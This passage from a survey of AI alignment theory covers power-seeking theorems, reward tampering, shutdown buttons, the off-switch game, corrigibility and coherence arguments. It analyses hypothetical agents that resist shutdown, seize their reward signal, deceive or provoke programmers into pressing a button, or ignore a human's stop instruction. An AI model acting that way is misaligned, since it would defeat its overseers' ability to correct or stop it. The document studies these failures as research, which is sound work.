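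Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems when they discuss real AI. They write that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to theorems of this kind and applies them to Turner and colleagues' result.

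### Retargetability

The proofs swap rewards between outcomes, and a swap can redirect even an agent that is far from optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replace the assumption that the agent is optimal with the assumption that it can be redirected in this way, a property they call retargetability.

Suppose a robot can end the day in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen, or in the hall. Its utilities for these outcomes are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in some order. In two of the six possible orders, a utility maximizer ends up off. A utility minimizer also ends up off in two. Suppose a satisficer picks at random among the outcomes with utility above 0.5. Off is one of two such outcomes in four of the six orders, and in those cases the satisficer chooses it half the time. Averaged over the six orders, all three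 agents end up off one time in three.

Two features of these rules produce the result. First, if we swap the utilities of off and the kitchen, the robot's chances of choosing them also swap, so the rule doesn't inherently favor any outcome. Second, a set of outcomes is always at least as likely to contain the robot's choice as any of its subsets. Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available plans has the first feature, whether or not the rule is sensible.

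The general theorem assumes less. It requires a setting that influences the decision, such as a utility function, and a larger set of outcomes that contains n copies of a small set. For every value of the setting that makes the small set more likely, n rearrangements must make the larger set more likely, and different starting values must not lead to the same rearranged value. Then, in each orbit, at least n values favour the larger set for each one that favours the small set. For the robot, n is 2, because either the kitchen or the hall can replace off.

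The 2021 paper left open whether a million possible exchanges would create a stronger tendency to seek power than one. Turner (2022) reports in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The newer results also don't require a finite number of options or an agent that can see the whole state of its environment.

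But these results still assume that the agent can reach the outcome it selects. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks a final configuration of the game at random and then plays competently to reach it will usually have to survive for a long time first. Even an agent that ignored its utilities and picked an outcome at random would avoid being off two times in three, if it could carry out whatever it picked. So the theorem applies to agents with very little in the way of goals, but only if they select among distant outcomes and then bring about the one they selected. As with the cleaning robot, the count of outcomes also depends on how the modeller divides them up.

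Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training, where the setting is the reward function that developers use and the result is the policy that training produces. If some rewards reliably produce policies that go to one place, then exchanging the rewards must produce policies that go to the other place at least as reliably. Researchers can partly test this by rewarding a simulated robot for running right, then for running left, and checking whether the trained behaviour changes to match.

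Training can easily lack this property. A learner that never finds a distant region of its environment won't learn to go there, however large the reward, because it never receives that reward. A system trained only to imitate people isn't retargetable by a utility function either, since its behaviour depends on the demonstrations it copies. Turner regards this as a possible advantage of imitation, because a system biased towards ordinary human behaviour is less likely to reach outcomes that require first gaining a great deal of power.

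### Goals that training leaves open

Inferring an agent's goals from its training requires a further assumption, because a trained agent might not pursue the reward it was trained on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for this by considering the training-compatible goal set, which contains all the reward functions consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. Many of these functions will assign different rewards to states the agent has never visited.

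Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from the set, and that the agent cares almost as much about later rewards as about present ones. They then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it encountered in training. They prove that under these conditions the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. They call the resulting incentives "probable" because they are likely to arise in trained agents, and "predictive" because they let us foresee behaviour in circumstances that training didn't cover.

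Suppose a robot trains in a warehouse and later enters an unfamiliar yard, where it can switch off for good, settle in a shed or settle in a garage. The warehouse rewards don't constrain the reward for any of these options. A goal that is compatible with the training stays compatible if we swap its rewards for being off and being in the shed. So we can count goals as before, and switching off is best under only about a third of the compatible ones.

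The argument fails if being off is not new. Suppose the robot often switched off in the warehouse and received a reward of 0.9 each time. Every goal compatible with training must then assign being off a reward of 0.9, so swapping that reward with the shed's usually produces a goal that doesn't fit the training. If rewards for the shed and the garage are uniform between 0 and 1, being off is best for 81% of the compatible goals. The theorem describes agents facing the choice for the first time, and developers have some control over whether an agent has faced it before.

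The random draw is harder to defend. Training may be far more likely to produce one goal than another, even if both fit the training rewards equally well. The theorem assumes that goals are about equally likely if they differ only by a swap of unseen rewards. Krakovna and Kramar drop the 2021 theorem's assumption that the agent does well by its training reward, but they still assume that it has a goal and pursues it competently in situations it has not encountered.

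### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Around 2020, when the theorems covered only optimal policies, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told Turner in an online discussion that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". He pointed out that the arrangement of a person's neurons that would give them the most descendants would probably include vast knowledge at birth, which doesn't help us understand actual people. The optimal policy for any environment like the real world would be impossibly complex and would take infinite computing power to find.

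Turner replied that researchers often use learning algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. Ngo answered that the proofs hold for algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and that almost none of them carry over to neural networks. Turner also argued that a simplified problem is a reasonable place to start, because if we understood why optimal agents seek power, we could check which of the reasons also apply to limited agents.

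Ngo's deeper objection was that adding realism to the model won't help, because an optimal policy is a table of right answers, whereas a skilled agent has to work its answers out. He compared the table to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list. We learn little from Block's machine about how intelligent beings think, and Ngo thought we learn no more from a table of optimal actions about how trained agents behave. He added that people can make sound predictions without knowing the optimum. For example, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but was confident that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

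Turner's best reply doesn't rely on optimality. We can't predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will open a game, but we can predict that he won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, a more intelligent agent should be able to see it too. Turner also gave an example of an unsound inference from optimal policies to real agents. Suppose that some intricate series of movements would make an agent all-powerful. The optimal policy for most goals would be to perform this series at once, but no real agent would know about it. Avoiding an off switch is much easier to think of, so the theorem is more informative about shutdown than about elaborate schemes.

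This still assumes an agent that compares plans by how well they serve a goal, and Ngo doubted that training would reliably produce one. He thought a network trained from scratch on a random reward would probably get stuck early at mediocre performance, without ever forming anything like a goal. It might also be easy for neural networks to learn to follow rules and hard for them to learn to plan towards outcomes, in which case agents could earn high rewards in training without developing a tendency to seek power. Turner accepted that the path of training matters and that the goals agents learn may differ from their rewards, but he maintained that studying the idealized case did no harm.

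Turner still gave the theorems a large role in his dissertation, dated May 2022. In it he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and he puts the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. The 70% estimate doesn't come from the theorems, which contain no probabilities for real systems.

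Turner later added a note to the old discussion, probably after the dissertation, saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree". He called this a serious error that had made his work much less useful. When he presented the retargetability paper, which appeared at a conference in late 2022, he likewise called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment work, though he said he was still proud of the original paper. By September 2024 he no longer felt so pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI.

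Turner didn't withdraw the mathematics. In the same note, he wrote that the theorems are interesting as results about internal utility functions, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. He meant a system that represents possible outcomes in its own terms, scores them, and uses the scores to plan. For such a system, the exchanges in the proofs would rearrange the scores it plans with. Someone who wanted to apply the theorems to a trained model would first have to find out whether it plans in this way, and over which outcomes. The reward function its developers wrote would not be enough to determine either.

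## Bayesian agents with fixed or uncertain rewards

The agents in the power-seeking theorems know how their environment works and what it rewards. A Bayesian agent may have to learn these things, and its behaviour then depends on what the modeller assumes it is uncertain about. It seizes control of its reward signal and keeps people away from the signal under one set of assumptions, but lets a person switch it off under another. In both cases it updates its beliefs by the same rule and maximizes expected utility.

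### The reward signal

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the most general agent of this kind, AIXI, in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward, and its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing them. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs get more weight. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has observed and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that, under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. AIXI is also separate from its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels.

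*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, considers agents that someone might actually build. In its main example, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. Its reward might depend on the number on the box, or on the number in front of the camera. These hypotheses predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a card with a 1 written on it. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes the same gap for an agent whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate but train it to want the sensory signal that an apricot produces.

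The agent can find out which hypothesis is right by holding up the card. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent plans for 1,000 days, and the test takes one day. If the reward follows the box, the agent gets 0 on the day of the test, because it does no useful work, and 0.6 on each of the other days, for a total of 599.4. If the reward follows the camera, the agent can leave the card in place and get 1,000. Without the test, it gets 600 either way. So the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. For an agent that plans only two days ahead, the threshold is about 43%.

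In this set-up the camera hypothesis is true, so the test confirms it, and the agent then tries to ensure that the camera always sees a 1. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* argues that the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, so it competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Each extra joule helps less than the one before, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, but this agent has no other use for the energy.

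Cohen restates the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about how its unknown environment works.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on that understanding.
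3. It is not likely to have a large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal, in favour of the goal its designers intended.
4. Testing one hypothesis against the other costs little according to both.
5. If we can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to be able to beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

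These assumptions are about an agent that Cohen has already described as "planning over the long-term toward a goal in an unknown environment", so the goal and the planning don't come from the assumptions. The second assumption makes the agent a rational planner, the third and fourth concern which goal it ends up with, and the last two make it powerful enough to succeed. The argument is therefore about how an agent assumed to be goal-directed might get a dangerous goal. Cohen argues separately that a system can't earn high rewards in many unfamiliar settings without trying to get reward, but other researchers dispute this.

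Cohen also describes agents for which the assumptions may fail. An agent that has only ever played chess will probably violate the third assumption, because "the world is a chess board" is a much simpler hypothesis than a planet containing a computer that simulates chess. The fourth may not hold for agents that care only about the near future, such as the two-day planner above. The fifth might fail for an agent sealed in a room with its human operator, if tripwires end the session whenever anything threatens the seal. Cohen expects few developers to take such precautions unless they are worried about this argument.

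### Adding a shutdown button

A fixed goal usually gives an agent a reason to prevent shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to remove that reason while leaving the rest of the goal unchanged. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents would resist by default. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted a utility function that makes the agent shut down if someone presses the button, but gives it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should also obey the button. Apart from these requirements, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

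The simplest candidate utility function rewards the normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button, and gives a fixed utility for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can give up 1 unit of normal utility either to deceive them, which lowers that chance to 10%, or to provoke them, which raises it to 90%.

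| Utility of shutting down | Do neither | Deceive | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent deceives the programmers if shutdown is worth too little to it, and provokes them into shutting it down if shutdown is worth too much. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens whenever such actions are available. An agent that couldn't reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm to get someone else to press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that designers can overcome the manipulation problem, and that such AIs would avoid some of the dangers of instrumental convergence.

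A value of 10 works in the table only because it equals the value of carrying on, which can change. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way round this for a scenario in which a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy a misbehaving AI. A very capable AI would simply take control of the detonator, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent gets a correction added to its shutdown utility, which depends on its first action a₁:

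f(a₁) = E[normal utility | not pressed; a₁] − E[shutdown utility | pressed; a₁]

E is the expected value. Whatever the agent does first, it now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the probability of a press. This fixes the problem in the table but creates two others.

First, the agent has no incentive to make the things it builds obey the button. If it writes software for heavy construction machinery, for example, it won't make even the slightest effort to ensure that the machines stop on command. Machines that kept running after a shutdown would lower the shutdown utility, but the correction would rise by the same amount, so the agent would lose nothing.

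The other problem arises because the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 if the arm presses the button. So the agent builds the arm, and in general it has an incentive to get itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

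Cohen has a similar worry about agents that believe nobody can press their off button. Such an agent won't guard the button, but it will still prefer plans that still work if it stops running for some other reason. It might set up a helper program to secure its reward, and switching off the original agent would not stop the helper.

### The off-switch game

All these agents treat their utility function as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility but isn't sure what that utility is. The robot can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

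Suppose a robot is deciding whether to clear out its owner's attic. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be pleased, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that it would throw away things she treasures, which is worth −20. She knows which is true, and we first assume that she always decides correctly.

- Clear the attic at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose it and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

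The robot waits, because she will switch it off only if clearing the attic would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait as the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative, which here is 6 − 0 = 6. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

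The benefit comes from what the robot can learn from her. If it could learn nothing about the attic from her decision, it could replace its uncertain utility with the average, −2, and behave the same way. It would then do best to switch itself off.

Deference also has no value once the robot knows the reward. If it knows that clearing the attic is worth 10, then acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it knows that the result would be −20, then waiting and switching off are both worth 0. The robot therefore has no reason to disable the switch or to preserve it, and even a small chance that the owner will make a mistake makes waiting worse than deciding for itself. If she errs 20% of the time, a robot that knows the value is 10 gets 8 on average by waiting and 10 by acting, so it bypasses her.

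A robot that is still uncertain can tolerate the same mistakes. With the original probabilities, waiting for an owner who errs 20% of the time is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2

which still beats −2 and 0. It stops being the best choice only if she errs more than about 43% of the time. If we keep her error rate at 20% and vary the robot's beliefs instead, it waits as long as it gives the good outcome a probability between a third and about 89%. Below that range it switches itself off, and above it, it clears the attic without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every case of this kind as a failure. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

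They also analyse a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the robot act, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets more valuable. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger if the robot is less certain and the person's decisions track the action's value more closely. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about the normal distribution and the form of the human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It proves that for any beliefs and any pattern of error, the robot's choice depends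 on only five statistics.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A robot with no idea what its owner wants doesn't know what to propose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. Suppose the attic robot could disable its switch, read the owner's old letters to find out for certain which things she treasures, and then decide. This would be worth 6, compared with 3.2 for waiting for an owner who errs 20% of the time. The robot's uncertainty would still give it a reason to seek information, but it would no longer need to get it from her.

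### What the robot takes as evidence

The game also assumes that the robot is trying to maximize its owner's utility and treats her decisions as evidence about that utility. Cohen argues that an agent in an unknown environment has to learn even this. If people inform it about its goal by letting it observe their choices, it has to consider the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical record of those choices, and under that hypothesis it has a reason to control the record. Whether the off-switch game is reassuring therefore depends partly on whether designers can fix in advance what the robot treats its owner's decisions as evidence of.

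A person's choices may not reveal exactly what she wants. Suppose a robot considers two goals equally likely. Under goal A, the person has one best action. Under goal B, that action and one other are equally good. If she takes the action that is best under both goals, and the robot assumes she picks at random between equally good actions, its probability for A rises only to two thirds. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that in cases like this, a robot that learns by observing such a choice remains uncertain about the true goal, however reliably the person chooses.

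Soares and colleagues had doubted in 2015 that uncertainty about utility would be enough to make an agent accept being turned off. In their example, programmers build an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction, expecting that if it does something alarming, they can tell it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain about what satisfies people, so it tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it isn't uncertain about whether satisfaction is the right goal, so it would still resist being turned off while it was drugging people.

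Carey (2017) made the objection precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to maximize a reward that only the human knows. Carey's robot chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human advises the robot. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and scores the −50 as +54. That robot expects at least 2 from the risky plan, so it ignores any advice against it. This loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.45, so the expected value is negative whatever strategy the human uses.

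Carey then adds a shutdown instruction that the human can give once the robot has begun the risky plan. The faulty robot ignores this too, since shutdown is worth 0 and it still expects at least 2 from continuing. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey, the human can recommend the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts the risky one, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can bypass the point at which the human can give the instruction, a faulty robot will do so and the losses return.

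Two fixes from the previous discussion don't help much. A large reward for shutting down makes robots that work properly shut down too, so they accomplish nothing. Compensating the robot for what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it, for example because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble as a sign error. In the attic example, suppose the true probability that the owner would be pleased is 60%, but the robot starts at 99%. The owner, who errs 20% of the time, tells it to stop. The robot updates to about 96%, which still gives clearing the attic an expected utility of about 8.8, so it carries on if it is free to ignore her. If it had given the bad outcome a probability of zero, no instruction could have changed its belief. The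 theorem about deference still holds, but it assumes the robot's beliefs are correct, and people most need an off switch when something in the robot is wrong.

Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it. He thinks this is feasible but leaves open how to make indifference-style compensation work.

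### Failure conditions and forecasts

Soares and colleagues say they don't expect anyone to attach a literal button to an AI using their techniques. They call their examples "toy models" for learning how to avoid undesirable incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple game that represents many complicated situations.

Toy models can support negative results even when they are unrealistic. If a utility function is supposed to make any agent corrigible, a single counterexample with a coin and a mechanical arm refutes the claim. Assuming a perfect maximizer is useful here because such an agent exploits every gap that designers have left in its incentives. Positive results in toy models are weaker evidence, because a robot that defers to its owner in one game may bypass her once it can learn from other sources or has a wrong prior.

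The defence also fits the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne if the paper is read as a conditional argument. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions. Anyone with a design can check which of the six assumptions it breaks, and Cohen's essay examines several proposals in this way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses one design in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. Cohen objects that such an agent could still tamper with the observations that go into the function, and that the proposed remedy works only if the agent already knows its environment.

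But the same essay also makes a forecast, which the defence doesn't cover. Cohen gives humanity at most a 61% chance of surviving AI that is capable of taking over the world. He adds 48% for people preventing dangerous agents, 3% for almost nobody building them carelessly, and 10% for the paper's assumptions reliably failing. The remaining 39% is his minimum probability of catastrophe. He deliberately chose generous figures and added them as if the routes to survival never overlapped.

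None of these numbers come from the conditional argument. Someone who thought developers would have little use for long-term planning agents could accept every step about the camera and the card and still replace the 3% with something much larger. The 3% depends more on whether people choose to build goal-directed agents than the 10% for the numbered assumptions does.

The negative results also cover only agents that maximize expected utility. After their attempts to combine a normal goal with a shutdown goal failed, Soares and colleagues wrote that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization altogether, though they did not know what could replace it.

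## Preferences over histories and the charge that expected utility is empty

Soares and colleagues thought that a correctable agent might have to give up utility maximization. But Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that every possible way of behaving maximizes some utility function, so being a utility maximizer constrains an agent very little. He also argues that the dangers usually blamed on expected-utility maximizers come from agents with goals.

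Shah was answering an argument that comes largely from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility can suffer losses that another strategy would have avoided. A superintelligent agent would correct any such failure that people could notice, so it will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous and conclude that superintelligent agents are too. Shah grants the argument from avoidable losses here but denies that the danger follows.

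### Any behaviour maximizes something

Take any policy π, and let a history h be the complete record of what an agent observes and does. Let U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

- An agent that follows π always produces a history with U = 1, whatever happens by chance, so its expected utility is 1.
- No policy can have an expected utility above 1, so π maximizes the expected value of U.

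Shah's own version gives the agent one point for each step at which it does what π would do. A researcher who had earlier helped publish the construction pointed out a problem. Suppose a robot twitches at every step, and its battery lasts three steps unless it spends one of them recharging, which gives it ten more. Twitching until the battery dies scores 3 points, while twitching twice, recharging and then twitching ten times scores 12. An agent maximizing this total would therefore recharge, and so has a reason to survive, even though the utility function was meant to describe a mindless robot. Shah had assumed a process that never ends, in which case either version works.

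Shah's main example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator controls its motors. Nothing in it calculates a utility, yet we can call it a perfect maximizer of a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes. If the robot breaks down, we can say that its utility function gave 1 to breaking down at that moment. The description fits whatever happens, so it doesn't help us predict anything. But Shah agrees that a superintelligent agent that wanted to twitch as much as possible could be a threat, since it might gather resources to keep itself twitching.

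His other examples are an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent that follows a policy that assigns a randomly chosen action to every possible history. Nobody can exploit these agents, because they have no preferences that a trade could frustrate. Shah thinks they could even be intelligent in principle, because an agent might have a very accurate model of the world, including how to bring about various outcomes, and never use it to choose its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that depends on what people choose to build, and he wants to show that a system's intelligence alone doesn't tell us that it has goals.

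The same construction weakens the common worry that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, and someone mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for errors about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah notes that utility functions with errors of this kind are a small, special group, and that all of them lead to goal-directed behaviour.

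Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is still useful as a compact way to describe choices, which is how Shah treats it. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Describing how an agent chooses between any two of them would take 45 comparisons, but if its preferences never go in a circle, a ranking of the ten is enough. Once we allow gambles, there are infinitely many ways to spread probabilities over the ten outcomes, yet ten numbers determine every choice of an agent that obeys the axioms. Those numbers can be anything, while the case for AI risk depends on which outcomes a system ranks highly.

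He also asks us to imagine a world without chance, in which the AI can foresee everything exactly. Most of the axioms concern gambles, so they don't apply there, and the only remaining requirement is that the agent's preferences don't go in a circle. If we think the AI would be just as dangerous in that world, then the danger can't come from the axioms about gambles, and it is hard to see how it could come from having preferences that aren't circular.

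### Moments and whole histories

A defender of the original argument could reply that nobody meant such strange utility functions. Yudkowsky's examples concern agents that care about states of the world, and some behaviour by such agents looks incoherent. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, examines whether restricting preferences to states of the world can save the argument.

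In one of these examples, a traveller pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. As with Grace's traveller to Paris, the money is wasted only if her preferences are about where she is. Yudkowsky presents the loop as a mistake, so he must have preferences over states in mind. But no theorem requires an agent's preferences to be about states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that highly capable agents will have such preferences.

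People often care about how events unfold over time, as well as about the state of the world at a given moment. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every one of the next thousand years. The state of the world at a single moment can't show whether she succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. He would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest, so adding his memories to the description of the state doesn't capture what he wants. Ngo thinks that most people's ethics partly concern more than outcomes, because people also care about keeping promises and acting decently. A rule that a service must finish within a set time and budget also concerns more than a single state.

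Even if the traveller's preferences are over states, her loop isn't clearly a mistake, because she doesn't return to the state she started from. When she gets back to San Francisco she is older, perhaps sunburned, and has new memories. Nobody faces exactly the same choice twice. Strictly speaking, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts one a second later has made two different choices, because the second offer came with the memory of having refused the first. We call this inconsistent because such differences don't matter to us, but no axiom forbids an agent from caring a great deal about them, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

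Philosophers have met the same difficulty with human choices. If we can always describe two options as different, no behaviour can show that a person has circular preferences. One proposed solution is to ask her whether she was distinguishing the options that finely. This works, but it relies on information about what she cares about that her choices alone did not provide.

The claim that advanced agents will look coherent has content only after we decide which differences between outcomes count. If we choose the differences that people find important, and leave out goals that extend over time, the claim may well be true, but the theorems no longer support it. Ngo recommends using Shah's notion of goal-directedness instead, because it is openly subjective and doesn't exclude goals that people have. He later added a note that he was no longer confident that his two definitions of coherence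 were useful, though he still stood by his overall argument.

### Off or on

The choice between states and histories also affects the power-seeking theorems. Suppose a robot first switches itself off or stays on, and then presses a red or a green button. If it is on, the button turns a lamp that colour. If it is off, the button does nothing. The three possible end states are off, red lamp and green lamp.

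Suppose first that the robot cares only about the end state, and that we draw a utility for each of the three end states independently from the same distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest utility, so "off" is best one time in three, and staying on is better under most goals.

Now suppose that the robot cares about what it does as well. There are four action histories:

- off, then red button
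- off, then green button
- on, then red button
- on, then green button

If we draw four random utilities, each history again has an equal chance of being best. Two of them begin with "off", so "off" is now best half the time. The robot's circumstances haven't changed, but the tendency to avoid shutdown has disappeared. The same is true for any distribution, because we can swap the utilities of "off, then red" and "on, then red", and do the same for green. The swap turns every goal that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, and vice versa.

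Turner, whose theorems the swaps come from, worked out this difference and found an intermediate case, in which an agent cares about the whole sequence of its observations but not about its own actions. Suppose the robot presses ten buttons instead of one and observes only the lamp. While the robot is on, the ten presses can produce 1,024 different sequences of colours. While it is off, it sees a dark lamp ten times, whatever it presses.

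| What the robot's utilities depend on | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Chance that "off" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end state | 1 | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| The sequence of lamp colours | 1 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,025 |
| The lamp colours and the robot's own actions | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 in 2 |

The robot's tendency to stay on is extremely strong if it cares about sequences of observations, weaker if it cares about the end state, and absent if it cares about sequences of both observations and actions. In Turner's example, an agent watches a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps, but flipping the first pixel at the start permanently ends its control. Turner writes that two people who each pick an atom at random from the universe are about 10¹¹⁷ times more likely to pick the same one than a random utility function over sequences of observations is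 to favour ending control.

How the modeller separates observations from actions therefore matters a lot. If the robot had a second camera pointed at its own hand, each observation would include its last action. There would then be as many possible sequences of observations after "off" as after "on", and the tendency would vanish. Turner concludes that convergent drives come from caring about observations or states of the world. An agent with a random utility function over everything it sees and does will tend to look as if it is twitching at random. He proved the result only for environments without chance, but he expects something similar in the others.

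He also connected this to coherence. Each set of preferences that obeys the axioms corresponds to a utility function, so the counts of utility functions also apply to coherent preferences. If we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over end states, we have some reason to expect it to stay on. If its preferences are over its own actions and observations, we can infer nothing about what it will do from their coherence alone.

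One commenter on Turner's result mentioned an experiment with chess programs that look some number of moves ahead, score the positions they find, and pick the move that leads to the best ones. The scores were random numbers, but programs that looked further ahead still beat programs that looked less far, because they tended to make moves that gave their pieces more freedom. They favored these moves because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain a very high random number. A program that looked only one move ahead would be choosing its moves at random, much like an agent that cares about its actions for their own sake. A program can therefore seek freedom of movement without a sensible goal, as long as it chooses moves by what comes after them.

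### Goals that depend on features

People who write objectives reward features, such as points scored or coal collected, rather than giving every state its own number. Turner has examined how this changes the share of reward functions that favour a given action. In one small environment, going left leads to two places, both marked with triangles, and going right leads to three, marked with circles or stars. If every place has its own reward, the theorems guarantee only that at least half of the rearranged reward functions favour going right. If the reward depends only on the shape, at least two thirds do, since there are two shapes on the right and one on the left.

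The tendency can also weaken when utility depends only on certain features of the outcome. If the robot's utility depends only on whether it is on or off, "off" is best for half of all random goals, even if there are a thousand ways to be on.

In another of Turner's environments, the features are the agent's coordinates. Going left takes the agent to (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 1). If the two coordinates have weights a and b, going right is worth a + b and going left is worth −(a + b). Swapping the weights doesn't change the sum, so the theorem doesn't apply. The agent goes right if its weights are positive and left if they are negative. Which is more common depends on the weights a designer might plausibly choose.

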